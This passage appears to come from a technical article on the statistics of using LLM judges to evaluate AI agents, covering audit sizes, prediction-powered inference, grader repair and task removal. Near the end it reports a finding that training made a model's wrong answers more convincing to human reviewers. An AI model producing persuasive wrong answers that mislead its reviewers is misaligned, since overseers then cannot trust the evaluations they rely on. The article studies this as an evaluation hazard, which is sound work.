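*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves an upper limit on this factor. When a judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its own task, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives and whichever unbiased method the team uses.

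The limit matters most for the newest and strongest agents. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, the grader above scores 83.5% of them correctly. This is lower than the agent's success rate, so the limit applies. The actual factor is 1.20, below the limit of 2. The limit does not apply when a strong judge grades a weak agent. Dorner and colleagues found in experiments that savings exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

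Comparing two versions usually saves even less than measuring one, because they tend to succeed on the same tasks. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions and the two are equally variable, Li shows that

extra value per label for a difference = extra value for a single score × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − rₑ)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. When r is 0.6 and rₑ is 0.2, the judge helps half as much in estimating the difference between the versions as it does in estimating a single score. The SWE-bench judges did not meet the first condition, but their results were similar. In the ideal case, a label used with the judge was worth 1.13 labels used alone for a single score, and 1.08 for a difference.

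On SWE-bench, labelling tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts produced intervals 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than those from labelling random tasks and ignoring the judge.

### How large an audit has to be

A team can estimate the size of a paired audit before it starts. To detect a true difference Δ between two versions with 80% power at the usual 5% level, it needs about

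n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ Δ²

tasks, where d is the share of tasks on which the versions have different outcomes and ρ is now the correlation between judged and true differences. Setting ρ to 0 gives the size without a judge.

Li gives an example in which two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different results on 25% of tasks. To detect that difference, the audit needs 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with a judge whose ρ is 0.46, the median on web tasks. Few agent benchmarks have that many tasks.

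A team needs to label fewer tasks if it only wants to know which version is better on the benchmark's own tasks, because the remaining uncertainty then comes only from the tasks it hasn't labelled. For a benchmark of 300 tasks, it needs to label 217 without a judge and 202 with one. With a ρ of 0.21, the median on SWE-bench, the judge would reduce the number of tasks to label by only about three. For 500 tasks, Li's figures are 305 without a judge and 276 with one.

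Small audits also make the intervals less reliable. With 20 audited SWE-bench tasks, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference 89.5% of the time, and with 160 they contained it 94.4% of the time. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum. Even with the smallest audits, the intervals were more reliable than those based on the judge alone, which contained the true difference in 80% of comparisons.

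### Repairing the grader or removing tasks

Repairing a grading rule removes the error at its source, and the corrected rule can grade later versions without new labels. But repairs can favour whichever version the team has examined most closely. Suppose two versions each succeed on half their runs, and a test suite wrongly rejects 20% of each version's successes. The team reads only the new version's rejected runs and fixes half of the errors. The errors it fixes all come from a coding style the old version doesn't use, so the new version's score rises by 5 points and the old version's doesn't change. Reading rejected runs from both versions would prevent this. Reading accepted runs too would show whether the looser tests now pass bad work.

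Adjusting a judge's scores for a suspected bias can also remove real differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge's scores for its preference for length. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people also rated longer summaries higher. After the correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

Removing broken tasks is quicker than repairing them, but it can bias a comparison if the team looks for them only among one version's failures. Suppose two versions each pass 60 of 100 tasks, and ten of the tasks have unfair tests. Each version passes four of those ten, and two of the tasks they pass are the same. If the team checks only the new version's failures, it removes six tasks. The new version keeps all its passes and scores 60 of 94, or 63.8%, while the old version loses two and scores 58 of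 94, or 61.7%. Checking every task that either version failed would have kept their scores equal.

Removing broken tasks changes what the benchmark measures, even if the removal is fair. If long tasks are broken more often, the remaining tasks will be shorter on average, and the score will depend less on performance on long tasks.

### Combining judges or labelling everything

A rule for combining judges' votes has to account for whether the judges are too lenient or too strict. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* compares two such rules for 14 lenient judges, which assessed feedback on 366 faulty student programs. A majority vote reduced the largest error in a model's score only from 17.6 to 14.8 points. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected reduced it to 2.8 points.

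The same rule would do harm with strict judges such as GPT-6 Sol. Choosing a rule based on the old version's runs is also a form of borrowed calibration.

AICET reduced the largest error to 1.2 points with a regression that estimates each judge's error rates from human labels for five models. The labels took about 200 person-hours. The method works only if those rates carry over to other models, as they seem to have done here. But AICET had human labels for only six models, so calibrating on five left only one for testing.

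On SWE-bench, averaging the three judges' stated probabilities reduced Li's average comparison error from 3.8 to 3.0 points, but differential error remained. Using the average of the three verdicts in PPI++ made each label as informative as up to 1.15 labels used alone, compared with 1.08 for a single judge. This is still a small saving in labels for three times as many judge calls.

If reviewers label every run, the score no longer depends on the judge. When two versions are close, this may take little more labelling than an audit, which already needs labels for 217 of 300 tasks. The result still depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they accept 5% of the old version's failures and 15% of the new version's, and both versions fail half their runs, the new version will falsely appear to lead by 5 points. Wen and colleagues found a larger rise in how often human reviewers accepted wrong answers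 after training had made a model's wrong answers more convincing. Neither PPI nor the Rogan–Gladen correction can remove this kind of error, because both treat the reviewers' labels as the truth.
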